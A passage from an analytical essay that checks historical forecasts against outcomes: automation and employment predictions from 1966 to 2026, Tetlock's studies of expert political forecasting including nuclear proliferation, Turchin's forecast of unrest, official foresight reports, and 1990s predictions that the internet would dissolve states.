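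*Technology and the American Economy*, which the commission published in February 1966, rejected the idea that productivity would soon be high enough to make paid work obsolete. A technological revolution big enough to do that should show up in output per hour, which had grown by about 2% a year before the end of the Second World War and 3.2% a year since. Outside farming, the growth rate had risen only from 2% to 2.5%. The commission called this a substantial acceleration but not a sharp break, and did not expect one in the next ten years.

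The commission explained unemployment by comparing economic growth with growth in productivity and the labour force. If output per hour grows by 3% a year and the labour force by 1.5%, the economy must grow by about 4.5% a year to keep unemployment steady, or a little less if working hours are falling. Between 1953 and 1960 it grew by only 2.4% a year. After 1960 growth averaged slightly more than 4.5%, helped by tax cuts from 1964, and unemployment fell. The commission concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work", as long as governments keep total spending high enough.

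Unlike the Triple Revolution committee, the commission gave numbers and a date. At its request, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected employment for 1975.

| | Projected for 1975 | Actual, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| People in work | 88.7 million | 86 million |
| Non-farm employees | 75.9 million | 77 million |
| Government employees | 14.8 million | 14.7 million |
| Manufacturing employees | 19.7 million | 18 million |
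| Unemployment rate | 3% (assumed) | 8.5% |

The projected job totals were close to the actual ones, although 1975 was a recession year. Unemployment was far higher than assumed, partly because about 94 million people had or wanted jobs, some three million more than the projection implied. The commission was too pessimistic about non-white workers. It warned that their unemployment rate would be about two and a half times the national rate even if they kept moving into better jobs at the recent pace, but it was about 1.6 times.

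The projection mostly extended post-war trends, the method that did best in Mullins's study of long-range forecasts. The commission wrote that if unemployment crept upward, public policy would be at fault rather than technology. That explanation is harder to test than the commission's numbers, because no unemployment figure could prove it wrong.

The two groups were closer on policy than on forecasts. The commission also recommended a minimum income for families and wanted the government to act as employer of last resort. It made no claim about the distant future, so the success of its forecast is little evidence of whether the Triple Revolution committee was wrong or merely early.

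### What the 47% meant

The next famous estimate came from *The Future of Employment* (2013), by the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey and machine-learning specialist Michael Osborne. They estimated that 47% of American jobs were in occupations at high risk of computerisation, and described these occupations as potentially automatable over "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". Counting from publication, that means between 2023 and 2033.

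To estimate how many jobs could be automated, Frey and Osborne met with machine-learning researchers and labelled 70 occupations as fully automatable or not, choosing the ones they were most confident about. They then took nine measures of each occupation from a government database, covering three things that were hard to automate: handling objects in awkward settings, originality, and dealing with people. A statistical model fitted to these labels and measures gave each of 702 occupations a probability of being automatable. The estimate included every job in an occupation that scored above 70%.

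The model reproduced their labels well, but this only shows that the labels were consistent with the nine measures. Nobody could yet check whether the labels would prove correct. The share of jobs counted as high risk also depends heavily on the 70% cutoff. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, found that the share would be 64% with a cutoff of 50%, and 31% with a cutoff of 90%. They also questioned some labels, such as the one that marked accountants as fully automatable.

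Frey and Osborne considered only whether machines might be able to do the jobs that existed in 2010. They left out new jobs, wages and the cost of the machines, and did not forecast an unemployment rate. Many readers still took their findings as a forecast of job losses. Frey and Osborne encouraged this reading by writing that high-risk occupations were "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon".

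### What happened to the jobs at risk

Several researchers have checked whether the occupations on such lists shrank.

| Study | Place and period | Jobs in at-risk occupations | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coelli and Borland | United States, 2013–18 | Up 7.4% | Up 10.9% in other occupations |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | United States, 2008–18 | Up 7.5% | Up 6.6% in all occupations |
| OECD | 21 countries, 2012–19 | Up 6% | Up 18% in low-risk occupations |

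Only Coelli and Borland tested Frey and Osborne's own scores. The Bureau of Labor Statistics followed 27 occupations that well-known writers on automation had used as examples. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, used its own lower estimate that 14% of jobs were at high risk. Its *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) compares the riskier half of occupations with the safer half.

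None of the at-risk groups shrank overall, and total employment grew. But in two of the three studies the at-risk occupations grew more slowly than the others, so the lists had some predictive value. The difference was clear with the OECD's scores. Countries with more jobs at risk did not have slower employment growth, possibly because automation made them more productive.

Frey and Osborne's scores did less well. Over five years, they predicted job growth no better than a method economists had used since 2003, which sorts occupations by whether the work is routine and whether it is manual. Coelli and Borland found that an occupation with a score of 100% grew about 6.6 percentage points less than one with a score of 0%. When they also sorted occupations by the older method, the gap shrank to 2.7 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Routine office and sales jobs grew by about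 1%, while the other groups grew by 11% to 12%.

Individual occupations can be cited for or against the predictions. A sceptical article in IndustryWeek reported that insurance underwriters, among the jobs rated most at risk, increased by 16.4% between 2013 and 2021, while recreational therapists, rated safest, fell by 8.9%. But the number of telemarketers, who were also at the top of the list, halved between 2008 and 2018. Across all occupations, the article found a weak correlation of 0.26 between the risk score and job loss.

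These checks cover only part of Frey and Osborne's forecast period, and they measure employment rather than what machines could do. An occupation can also grow after machines take over some of its tasks, if lower prices attract enough customers. Growth in at-risk jobs is therefore strong evidence against forecasts of mass unemployment but only weak evidence against the claim that machines could do the work.

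### Local losses and votes

A country can gain jobs overall while particular towns lose them. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared American areas with more and fewer industrial robots between 1990 and 2007. They estimated that each additional robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4%. The country added roughly one robot per thousand workers in that time, so the national effect was small. But the robots were concentrated in car-making areas such as Detroit.

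Voters in such places may have reacted by supporting Donald Trump in 2016. Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen found in *Political Machinery* (2018) that he did better in areas more exposed to robots. They calculated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton, and made her president, if exposure to robots had not increased in the years just before the election. David Autor and colleagues had already calculated that the same three states would have gone to Clinton if imports from China had grown half as fast.

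Trump won each of these states by less than one percentage point, so almost anything that moved a few voters could have decided the result. Both studies can be right without either robots or trade being the main reason people voted as they did. The three states switched back to the Democrats in 2020, although robots were still in use there.

These studies support a weaker version of the 1964 forecast, in which job losses in some regions change who wins a close election. They do not support the stronger version, because the countries they describe still chose their leaders by vote. Current scenarios in which people lose their political bargaining power along with their jobs require demand for labour to fall almost everywhere, which had not happened by 2024 after either wave of predictions.

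### Generative AI and the evidence in 2026

Frey and Osborne reassessed their work in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Frey (2023), in *Generative AI has potential to disrupt labour markets*, said AI might now replace people in many tasks done remotely, but in-person relationships would keep their value. The two expected firms to keep people checking the output because AI makes mistakes, and thought AI less likely to be used where errors have serious consequences, as in driving. Frey told Fortune (2023) that the technology suited "sequels rather than breakthroughs". In an article for the University of Oxford, they wrote that many jobs would be automated, "but not because of the latest wave of Generative AI".

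This forecast was more cautious than the one most people had read into the 47%. Frey and Osborne expected that, without major breakthroughs, the three difficulties they had identified in 2013 would keep limiting automation for the foreseeable future. In *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) argue that AI has since reduced all three. They describe robots that recover after dropping an object, and companies whose programmers mostly review code written by AI. A newer measure, based on how people use Microsoft's Copilot assistant, ranks writing, programming and customer service among the most exposed work. Frey and Osborne had rated many of these occupations as relatively safe.

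Broady and colleagues also compared both measures with official American data on jobs and wages from 2019 to 2024. Occupations that Frey and Osborne had rated as high or moderate risk had weaker employment growth than low-risk ones, though wages rose in all three groups. Occupations where AI was most useful, by contrast, gained both jobs and pay overall. The pandemic makes both findings hard to interpret because it emptied restaurants, hotels and offices, some of which later refilled, for reasons unrelated to automation.

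The data also end in 2024, before most of the recent advances in AI. More recent evidence is mostly announcements. Broady and colleagues cite a count by the recruitment firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which found that American employers announced about 301,000 job cuts in the first four months of 2026. Some technology companies were cutting staff while spending more on AI, and the firm suggested that the money for those jobs was going to AI even where AI was not doing the work. For comparison, American employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month.

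This evidence is not yet enough to settle the argument between the committee of 1964 and the commission of 1966. The commission was right about its own decade because machines took over some tasks but left plenty of work that people did better. Whether that remains true depends on how much of the new work AI can also do, and employment figures from 2024 do not measure that.

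## Political experts' probability forecasts, 1984 to 2022

Frey and Osborne gave every occupation a probability of being automatable, but hardly anyone who predicted wars, revolutions or new nuclear powers gave probabilities. In the mid-1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking political experts for them and keeping the answers to check against what happened. The first round began before Mikhail Gorbachev took power in the Soviet Union in 1985, and the longest-range forecasts that Tetlock has fully scored came due in 2022.

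### Twenty years of forecasts

Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports the main study. He recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on political and economic trends, among them economists, political scientists, journalists and intelligence analysts. They typically had a doctorate and about 12 years of experience. They made their forecasts anonymously, about countries inside and outside their own fields.

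Most questions offered three answers. One asked whether defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same as a share of a country's budget over the next ten years. The expert divided ten points among the answers, so six points meant 60%. Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, put the total at 82,361 forecasts by 2003. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner give about 28,000 in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), presumably because they counted each three-way question as one forecast instead of three.

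Tetlock compared the experts' forecasts with several benchmarks. The crudest, which he called the "dart-throwing chimpanzee", gave every answer the same probability. The others were simple rules, such as expecting each country's recent trend to continue, and statistical models that predict a quantity from past values of that quantity and related ones.

On average the experts did only slightly better than chance, and the statistical models beat them easily. Specialists on a country did about as well as experts from other fields. George Wise likewise found that expertise in a subject was unrelated to the accuracy of technological predictions. Gardner and Tetlock think that knowledge stops improving forecasts at about the level of an attentive reader of a good newspaper.

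The experts were also overconfident. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said that events they called 90% likely happened about 70% of the time. The experts overestimated the chance of change too, and specialists did so even more than outsiders, according to *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of the book.

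The result doesn't prove that experts know nothing, although it is often quoted as if it did. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, reports that Berkeley undergraduates who answered the same kind of question did far worse than the experts. He also reports the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that Tetlock chose hard questions and offered only sensible answers. Leaving out absurd answers, such as economic growth of a million per cent, greatly helped random guessing. This is a good reason to ignore the comparison with guessing, but it doesn't explain why the experts lost to a rule that continued recent trends, since the rule faced the same questions.

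### Foxes and hedgehogs

Tetlock found that education, experience, access to secret information and left-right ideology made no significant difference to experts' accuracy, and that famous experts did slightly worse than obscure ones. The strongest predictor of accuracy was their style of thinking. Using a questionnaire and terms from an essay by Isaiah Berlin, Tetlock placed the experts on a scale from hedgehogs, who rely on one big idea, to foxes, who draw on many.

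Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* lists scores on one of the book's combined measures of accuracy, where the average expert gets 0 and higher scores are better.

| Forecaster or rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Statistical models using several past values | 0.07 |
| Continuing each country's recent trend, cautiously | 0.035 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| All experts | 0 |
| Giving every answer the same probability | −0.01 |
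| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Using base rates from the recent past | −0.025 to −0.045 |

Foxes forecast more accurately than the chimpanzee baseline, which hedgehogs failed to match. The rule that continued each country's trend was more accurate than both groups. A rule can also be too simple, since the one that used recent base rates (last row) was no more accurate than the hedgehogs.

Hedgehogs did worse in their own fields than outside them. Tetlock's explanation is that knowledge gave them more ways to defend their theory. When events went against a forecast, hedgehogs changed their probabilities by only 19% as much as Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, required. Foxes changed theirs by 59% as much. When events matched the forecast, the figures were 80% for hedgehogs and 60% for foxes.

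Experts who had been wrong often replied that the event had nearly happened, or that they were wrong only about the timing. They rarely accepted these excuses from their rivals. Tetlock tried giving credit for near misses, but the hedgehogs matched the foxes only when the credit was implausibly large. Some hedgehogs argued that they were right about long-run trends that would not show within a few years. But the hedgehogs believed in very different trends, so only a few could have been right.

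Much of the gap seems to come from overconfidence rather than ignorance. When Tetlock averaged all the hedgehogs' forecasts, the average was about as accurate as the foxes' average, because the errors of optimists and pessimists cancelled out. It also beat 95% of individual hedgehogs. Tschoegl and Armstrong think this explains why people still pay for hedgehogs' opinions. Tschoegl, who had spent six years forecasting the Japanese economy for a bank in Tokyo, had noticed that fund managers consulted several forecasters to learn the range of plausible outcomes as well as the middle. A hedgehog who is wrong most of the time can still help to mark the edge of that range.

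The economist John Cochrane defended hedgehogs on different grounds, according to Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedgehogs* (2011). He thinks nobody can do well at the unconditional forecasts Tetlock scored, but that hedgehogs do well at conditional ones, such as how a large stimulus will change economic growth. Predictions about technology and politics are often conditional too. Conditional forecasts are hard to score because someone has to estimate what would have happened without the stimulus or the technology. Tetlock's results include few of them, so they can't show whether Cochrane is right.

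### How scenarios raise probabilities

Many planners have experts work through detailed scenarios to make them more open-minded. Tetlock tested this method with questions such as whether Canada would break up, asked while Quebec's separatists were pressing for a referendum. Experts first gave the basic outcomes probabilities that added up to 100%. He then divided those outcomes into more detailed stories, involving separatist election wins, referendum results, economic downturns and degrees of acrimony, and asked for the probability of each.

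The probabilities that forecasters gave to the detailed stories added up to 158% on average, and to 209% among foxes (those who draw on many ideas rather than one big theory), although the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes cannot add up to more than 100%. The totals were more inflated when the stories were more detailed. LeCompte reports that the inflation was greater for experts than for outsiders, and greater for stories of change than for stories of continuity.

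This can distort a forecast even after someone corrects the total. Suppose an expert gives a country a 20% chance of breaking up. Asked about four different routes to a break-up, the expert finds each one believable and gives it 15%, which adds up to 60%. If the scenarios in which the country survives add up to 100%, the total is 160%. Scaling everything down to 100% leaves a 37.5% chance of a break-up, nearly twice the original figure, although the expert has learned nothing new about the country.

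Similarly, in Tetlock's exercise, when he pointed out the error, hedgehogs mostly went back to their first answers, while foxes kept part of the inflated ones. The foxes' accuracy therefore fell to about the hedgehogs' level. The limited evidence on accuracy suggests that scenarios are a poor way to estimate how likely something is, though they may still help planners notice possibilities they had missed. A vivid account of a future upheaval will probably make it seem more likely to readers, and careful, open-minded readers may be the most affected.

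### Forecasts for 2022

Hardly any of the forecasts Tetlock collected for ten years or more ahead had come due when his book appeared. He told the online magazine Edge (2015) that it was very hard for anyone to do appreciably better than random guessing on questions about five years ahead. In 2022 he could check a small set of forecasts for up to 25 years ahead, and some were much better than he had led people to expect.

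In 1988 he had asked 13 people for the probability that each of 21 potential nuclear powers would declare itself a nuclear state and prove it with a test within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he put the same question to 34 people, again about 21 candidates. He also asked them 40 questions about whether countries would lose territory to secession or have their borders changed by force or negotiation.

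Four of the 13 people in 1988 counted as proliferation specialists, as did 11 of the 34 in 1997. Nine of the 1997 group counted as border specialists. The others were also well educated, so Tetlock and colleagues were comparing specialists with informed generalists rather than with the public.

Three countries on the nuclear lists tested weapons, India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Borders changed in nine of the 40 cases. For example, South Sudan seceded, and Russia seized land from Georgia and Ukraine.

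The raw Brier scores for borders and for nuclear weapons aren't directly comparable, because borders changed more often. Tetlock and colleagues therefore split each score into parts:

Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution

Uncertainty is the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate, which is also the score a forecaster gets by giving every case the true base rate. Resolution is the credit a forecaster gets for giving higher probabilities to cases where the event happened than to cases where it didn't.

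About 8.6% of the proliferation specialists' nuclear forecasts were about events that happened, so the uncertainty term of their Brier score was 0.086 × 0.914, or 0.078. Their calibration error was 0.002 and their resolution 0.046, which gives a Brier score of 0.002 + 0.078 − 0.046 = 0.034. Someone who always forecast the base rate would have scored 0.078, so the specialists' error was about 56% lower.

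| Forecasters | Brier score | Uncertainty | Share of error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation specialists, on nuclear status | 0.034 | 0.078 | 56% |
| Others, on nuclear status | 0.057 | 0.076 | 25% |
| Border specialists, on borders | 0.097 | 0.128 | 24% |
| Others, on borders | 0.092 | 0.128 | 28% |

(The uncertainty for nuclear status differs slightly between the groups because the 1988 and 1997 lists had different outcomes and the groups had different mixes of people from each year.)

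Informed generalists removed about a quarter of the error on both subjects. The proliferation specialists did better than that, but the border specialists did not. Since all four groups were well calibrated, nearly all of the proliferation specialists' advantage came from distinguishing the countries that would go nuclear from those that wouldn't. They gave the countries that did go nuclear an average chance of 72% over 25 years, compared with 9% for the countries that didn't. The others gave 52% and 13%.

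This baseline is demanding because it relies on the true base rates, which nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known. People could have used the no-change baseline at the time.

| Brier score at each horizon | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear status: others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear status: no change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
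| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: no change | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

The proliferation specialists only matched the no-change rule at five years, when almost nothing had changed, but at 25 years their error score was less than half the rule's. Both groups also beat the rule on borders, though their errors grew about two and a half times as fast there as on nuclear status.

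The border forecasters underestimated the probability of change on average, whereas forecasters in Tetlock's main study had overestimated it. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that people expect too much change in the short term and too little in the long term. But the border forecasters' probabilities were too low even at five years, so the time horizon alone doesn't explain the difference. How often change happens in the sample probably matters too, and wars and secessions were fairly common among the cases Tetlock chose.

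### How much the follow-up can show

Tetlock and colleagues describe their study as small and flawed. They had never made the 25-year questions a priority, because few people expected to find any skill that far ahead. The forecasters spent about an hour on the nuclear questions, roughly a minute per probability. They could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so someone who thought the chance was 4% had to write zero. As a result, 65% of the answers were zero.

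The specialists also identified themselves. In 1988, people counted as specialists if they agreed that a good portion of their careers had involved nuclear weapons, strategy or proliferation.

The difference between specialists and others on nuclear status was highly significant, but the test overstated the sample size by treating 126 combinations of country and horizon as separate cases. A country's 5-, 10- and 25-year outcomes are closely linked, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status. Judging by the averages, about half of the specialists' lead at 25 years came from giving those three countries higher probabilities than non-specialists did, and the other half from giving the other countries lower ones. If any of the three governments had decided otherwise, the result might look rather different.

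The choice of questions also limits the evidence. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately asked about things that change slowly, but not so slowly that nothing would happen. A sceptic could say that they asked easy questions about a calm period, and that any newspaper reader could have ruled out Sweden and Brazil going nuclear. They reply that the specialists still did better on a short list of hard cases, even one that contained only the three countries that did go nuclear. That answers part of the objection, but it can't show how experts would do on a question about something that has never happened.

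In 1997 Tetlock asked whether nuclear weapons, last used in combat in 1945, would be used in combat again within the next 10, 25, 50 or 100 years.

| Average probability of nuclear use | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation specialists | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
| Others | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |
| Constant risk of 0.5% a year | 5% | 12% | 22% | 39% |

The last row is a calculation, not a forecast. The specialists' answers are close to what a steady risk of 0.5% a year would give, except at 50 years. The others' answers are less consistent, since 13% in ten years implies a risk of about 1.4% a year and 42% in a century implies about 0.5%. The specialists were also better at working out how risk builds up over time in the main nuclear questions.

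The specialists had better Brier scores on nuclear war because they gave it lower probabilities and no war happened. If one had broken out between 1997 and 2007, they would have scored worse than the others, 0.85 against 0.73. The forecasters who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile also had worse scores, but a single outcome isn't enough to tell whether they were wrong or the world was lucky.

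Tetlock and colleagues suggest scoring such forecasts with a logarithmic rule, which penalises forecasters much more heavily than the Brier score does when something they gave a tiny probability happens. If a catastrophe occurs, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance gets a Brier score of 0.98, and one who gave it 5% gets 0.90, which is almost as bad. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalties are 4.6 and 3.0. This gives forecasters more reason to think hard about whether a disaster is very unlikely or only fairly unlikely.

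### Why specialists did better than the public warnings

Yusuf's survey shows that published forecasts of nuclear proliferation were mostly far too high, so it is surprising that specialists did well in a study of the same subject. The question format probably helped, because Tetlock's forecasters had to consider countries one by one, while the best-known public warnings gave a total, such as Kennedy's fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by 1975. The specialists' 25-year probabilities for a list of 21 candidates add up to between three and four new nuclear states. The actual number was three from the 1988 list and two from the 1997 list.

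The probabilities given by people without special knowledge also add up to fewer than four, so even they were not alarmist when they had to answer country by country.

The format also let forecasters say that a country might build a bomb but probably wouldn't. The CIA's 1975 list of ten possible nuclear states gave no probabilities. If each name is read as a 100% chance, the list's Brier score is 0.80, because only two of the ten predictions came true. If each is read as a 20% chance, the score is 0.16.

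Tetlock also promised the forecasters anonymity, so none of them could become famous for predicting a nuclear-armed Japan. He and his colleagues had thought that specialists might still exaggerate the danger to make their subject seem important, but specialists overestimated proliferation less than the others did. The main study found that overconfident experts got more media attention. Robert McNamara's private ratings in 1963 were a better guide than Kennedy's public totals, which also suggests that public forecasts are more exaggerated.

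None of these explanations has been properly tested, because Tetlock did not ask a second group to make the same forecasts in public or without numbers. The later date is a rival explanation, since by 1988 the Non-Proliferation Treaty had been in force for 18 years and forecasters had seen that Sweden, West Germany and many other countries had not built the bombs earlier experts expected. People writing in 1960 had far fewer cases to learn from.

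The specialists did have useful knowledge. One of them, explaining a set of forecasts in 1997, wrote that many states could build a nuclear bomb but "powerful forces deter them", that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers, and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away from a bomb. North Korea tested one nine years later. Tetlock and colleagues think four questions might reproduce most of the specialists' judgement: whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it thinks its survival is at stake, whether allies or treaties could reassure it, and whether outside pressure or help could persuade it to stop.

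They suggest that border changes were harder to predict than nuclear proliferation because the science is weaker, with no equivalent of engineering for secession. That can only be part of the reason, since the hard part of predicting proliferation has usually been knowing who wants a bomb. Another reason is that a weapons programme takes years and leaves evidence that specialists can follow, while a border can move within weeks of a war that few people expected.

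A forecast that a country will acquire nuclear weapons is also a forecast that it will adopt a technology, while secession and conquest are political outcomes. The specialists' success is therefore evidence that people can sometimes predict which states will adopt a technology over 25 years. Neither set of questions covered how nuclear weapons would affect politics, apart from whether anyone would use them.

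### Turchin's forecast of unrest

Peter Turchin, who studies cultural evolution and history with mathematical models, is the best-known recent forecaster of political upheaval to use a formal method. When *Nature* asked scientists in 2010 about the next decade, he wrote that it was "likely" to bring "growing instability" to western Europe and the United States. He attributed this to falling living standards for ordinary people, too many members of the elite competing for power, and weakening states. Technology was not one of his main causes.

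Turchin's model combines measures of these pressures into an index of political stress. He had also compiled records of 1,590 violent events, including riots, lynchings and terrorism, for *Dynamics of political instability in the United States, 1780–2010* (2012). In these records he saw a very long wave and a shorter cycle of about 50 years, with peaks around 1870, 1920 and 1970, so another peak seemed due around 2020. Three peaks are weak evidence for a cycle, but the stress index gave him a separate reason to expect unrest.

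Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, compared the forecast with counts of protests and riots. According to the science writer Elyse DeFranco, they found that unrest had risen in the United States since 2010, with a similar trend in Britain, France, Italy and Spain.

The forecast deserves credit for correctly predicting, in print and ten years ahead, that unrest would grow. Turchin stresses that it did not simply continue the trend of the time, and a no-change forecast would have missed the rise. But the forecast said "likely" without giving a numerical probability, and "growing" could describe anything from a slight increase to a civil war. The counts come from press reports, which can rise with coverage as well as with unrest. Turchin also helped to judge his own forecast. Protests grew in many other parts of the world in the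 2010s, so a rise in five Western countries is weak evidence for his explanation. In January 2021, after the assessment came out, a crowd stormed the US Capitol to stop Congress from confirming Joe Biden's election, but Congress confirmed it that night. The 2010 forecast was too vague to show whether readers should have expected the attack, or expected it to fail.

Independent tests of Turchin's type of theory are rare. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of research in his field, found 35 works that mainly used it. Only two set out to test it, and one of those was Turchin and Korotayev's assessment.

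Turchin is hard to place on Tetlock's scale. He explains both the fall of empires and the unrest of modern democracies with one theory, which seems typical of a hedgehog, but he also uses formal models, which did best in Tetlock's main study. One correct forecast isn't enough to show whether it is fairer to compare him with the hedgehogs or with the models.

### What official foresight got wrong

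Governments and international bodies also publish long-range forecasts, usually as reports on global trends. *What we got wrong*, by the EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), reviewed failed predictions of many kinds, including some of the EU's own. It gives six reasons for the errors: forecasters stayed too close to the present, extended trends in a straight line, assumed that something new must replace something old, were swayed by fear or hope, or lacked knowledge, or the forecast itself prompted a policy change that prevented the outcome.

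The EU's 2012 report *Global Trends to 2030* shows how the first and fourth can combine. Published soon after the Arab uprisings of 2011, it predicted a world more favourable to democracy. It also said that the spread of human rights was making the use of force less legitimate, and that cyberspace would be "largely and increasingly an area of freedom of expression". EUISS regards these as hopes rather than forecasts based on evidence. The report also predicted that people would feel empowered as members of a global community, which EUISS says nobody can check.

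EUISS calls the first error "status quo bias", but the error is consistent with Tetlock's finding that experts predict too much change. The report predicted a great deal of change, based on the assumption that a recent burst of democratic protest was the start of a lasting trend. A forecaster who applied the no-change baseline in 2012 would have expected roughly as much democracy and war as before, and would have been more accurate.

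The US National Intelligence Council made a different mistake in 2000, when it expected Russia to keep declining as a world power until 2015. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and sent its air force to Syria in 2015. EUISS blames the mistake partly on the loss of Russia specialists in the US government after the Cold War, and partly on too much attention to the Russian economy, which did perform poorly but didn't stop Russia from using force.

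After the uprisings of 2011, James Clapper, the American director of national intelligence, defended his analysts to Congress by saying that they had often reported the forces that could cause unrest in the Middle East but could not know when something would set them off. Gardner and Tetlock accept much of this defense, since a protest can grow or collapse depending on what each person expects the others to do. But those forces had been present for decades, so a warning based on them would have been equally correct in any of those years. For the warning to be useful to a government, analysts would have had to say whether the risk was higher in 2010 than in 1990, which requires a probability.

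EUISS recommends that forecasters regularly review their own statements and keep score, but its article doesn't do this. It covers only failed predictions, not correct ones or events that nobody predicted, so it can't show how often official foresight is right or which of the six errors is most common. It also makes at least one doubtful forecast, that translation will always need a human translator. By 2026 people were routinely reading machine translations that no translator had checked.

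## The internet, states and dictators: predictions made from 1989 to 2012

From the late 1980s, politicians, computer scientists and investors predicted that digital technology would take power away from governments. Some thought it threatened only dictators, while others expected democratic states to dissolve as well. EU analysts were still hopeful in 2012, when they predicted that cyberspace would be largely an area of free expression.

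### Reagan and Clinton on communism

Ronald Reagan, who had left the White House in January, gave a lecture in London on 13 June 1989, nine days after the Chinese army crushed the protests around Tiananmen Square. In a much-quoted line, he predicted that the David of the microchip would bring down the Goliath of totalitarianism. He said the communications revolution had started an unstoppable movement towards democracy in the Communist world, according to Learning on Screen's *Ronald Reagan speech at Guildhall in London* (1989), a catalogue entry for a recording of the lecture.

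Communist governments fell across Eastern Europe within months, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, so the political half of the forecast quickly came true in Europe. Crediting the microchip is much harder. Few people in the Soviet bloc had a computer, and most news from abroad reached them by radio or television. Foreign television didn't always turn people against their rulers. The political scientists Holger Lutz Kern and Jens Hainmueller found in 2009 that East Germans who could watch West German channels had been more satisfied with their government than those in places like Dresden, where reception was too poor. The Communist Party still rules China, where most of the people under communism in 1989 lived.

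Bill Clinton made a similar prediction about China while asking Congress to give the country permanent normal trading rights. Clinton (2000), in *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies*, joked that China's attempt to control the internet was like trying to nail Jell-O to the wall. The line has become a standard example of naive optimism, but some of the speech's other forecasts were good.

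| Clinton's forecast | Type | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Internet addresses in China will grow from 9 million to over 20 million in 2000 | Adoption | Right: China counted about 22 million users at the end of the year |
| China will end tariffs on information technology by 2005 | Policy | Right |
| As state firms shrink, the government will have fewer ways to control people's lives | Political effect | Partly right: most city workers now have private employers, but the police have far more data about them |
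| Controlling the internet will be hopeless | Capability | Wrong |
| Economic innovation and political empowerment will "inevitably go hand in hand" | Political effect | Wrong so far |

Clinton did say that trade would not guarantee political reform, only make China face the choice sooner. That prediction is too vague to score, but "inevitably" is definite enough.

Despite the joke about Jell-O, the Chinese government had ways to control information online. The cables into China pass through a few gateways, where the authorities can block foreign sites, and the companies that run Chinese sites have offices and staff within reach of the police. The government made these companies responsible for what their users post. In a 2013 study of deleted posts, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that the censors left a lot of criticism of officials online and concentrated on posts that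 might bring people onto the streets.

Demand for forbidden news was also weaker than Clinton supposed. In a study published in 2019, the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave students in Beijing free tools to get around censorship. Nearly half never used them, and those who did spent hardly any time on foreign news. When the researchers rewarded students for reading foreign news for a few months, the students kept reading it afterwards. Access alone therefore had little effect, partly because some students did not know the value of the news they were missing.

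### Predictions that the state would dissolve

Nicholas Negroponte, the head of MIT's Media Lab, went further than either president. In his 1995 book *Being Digital* he expected the nation-state to evaporate like a mothball, going straight from solid to gas. Two years later he told a conference in Brussels that in twenty years, children used to finding out about other countries with a mouse would not know what nationalism was. The twenty years ended in 2017, a year after Britain voted to leave the European Union and Donald Trump won the American presidency on the slogan "America First".

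In *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (1996), John Perry Barlow, a Grateful Dead lyricist who had co-founded a group to defend freedom online, told governments that they had no sovereignty there and no means of enforcement that anyone need fear. Mark Poster, a historian, wrote in 1995 that nation states were "at a loss when faced with a global communication network", according to Elon University's archive of predictions. Both claims partly expressed what the writers wanted, and as forecasts they soon failed. In 2000 a French court ordered the American company Yahoo to keep French users away from auctions of Nazi memorabilia. Yahoo had argued that this was impossible, but within months it banned most such items from its auctions.

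Book and Frontani made the nearest thing to a systematic collection of these predictions. They searched the *New York Times*, *Wired* magazine, other newspapers and *Being Digital* and found 244 predictive statements, mostly from 1993 to 1995. They sorted the statements by subject and by the four types Pool had used for predictions about the telephone, but did not score their accuracy because most were too loosely worded.

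Even so, Book and Frontani conclude that "the successful predictions far outweigh what is absent". They were comparing the predictions that had come true with developments that nobody had predicted, such as the growth of online advertising and the financial crisis of the US Postal Service. This isn't a success rate, because they counted neither group and left failed predictions out of the comparison.

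A few of the statements have dates or numbers, and these can be checked. The verdicts below are not Book and Frontani's.

| Prediction | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million American users by the end of the decade | Vinton Cerf, one of the internet's designers, 1992 | Right |
| 300 million users worldwide by the end of the decade | Cerf, 1994 | Close: about 280 million in 1999 and 400 million in 2000 |
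| A billion users by 2000 | Negroponte, 1995 | Wrong: it took until 2005 |
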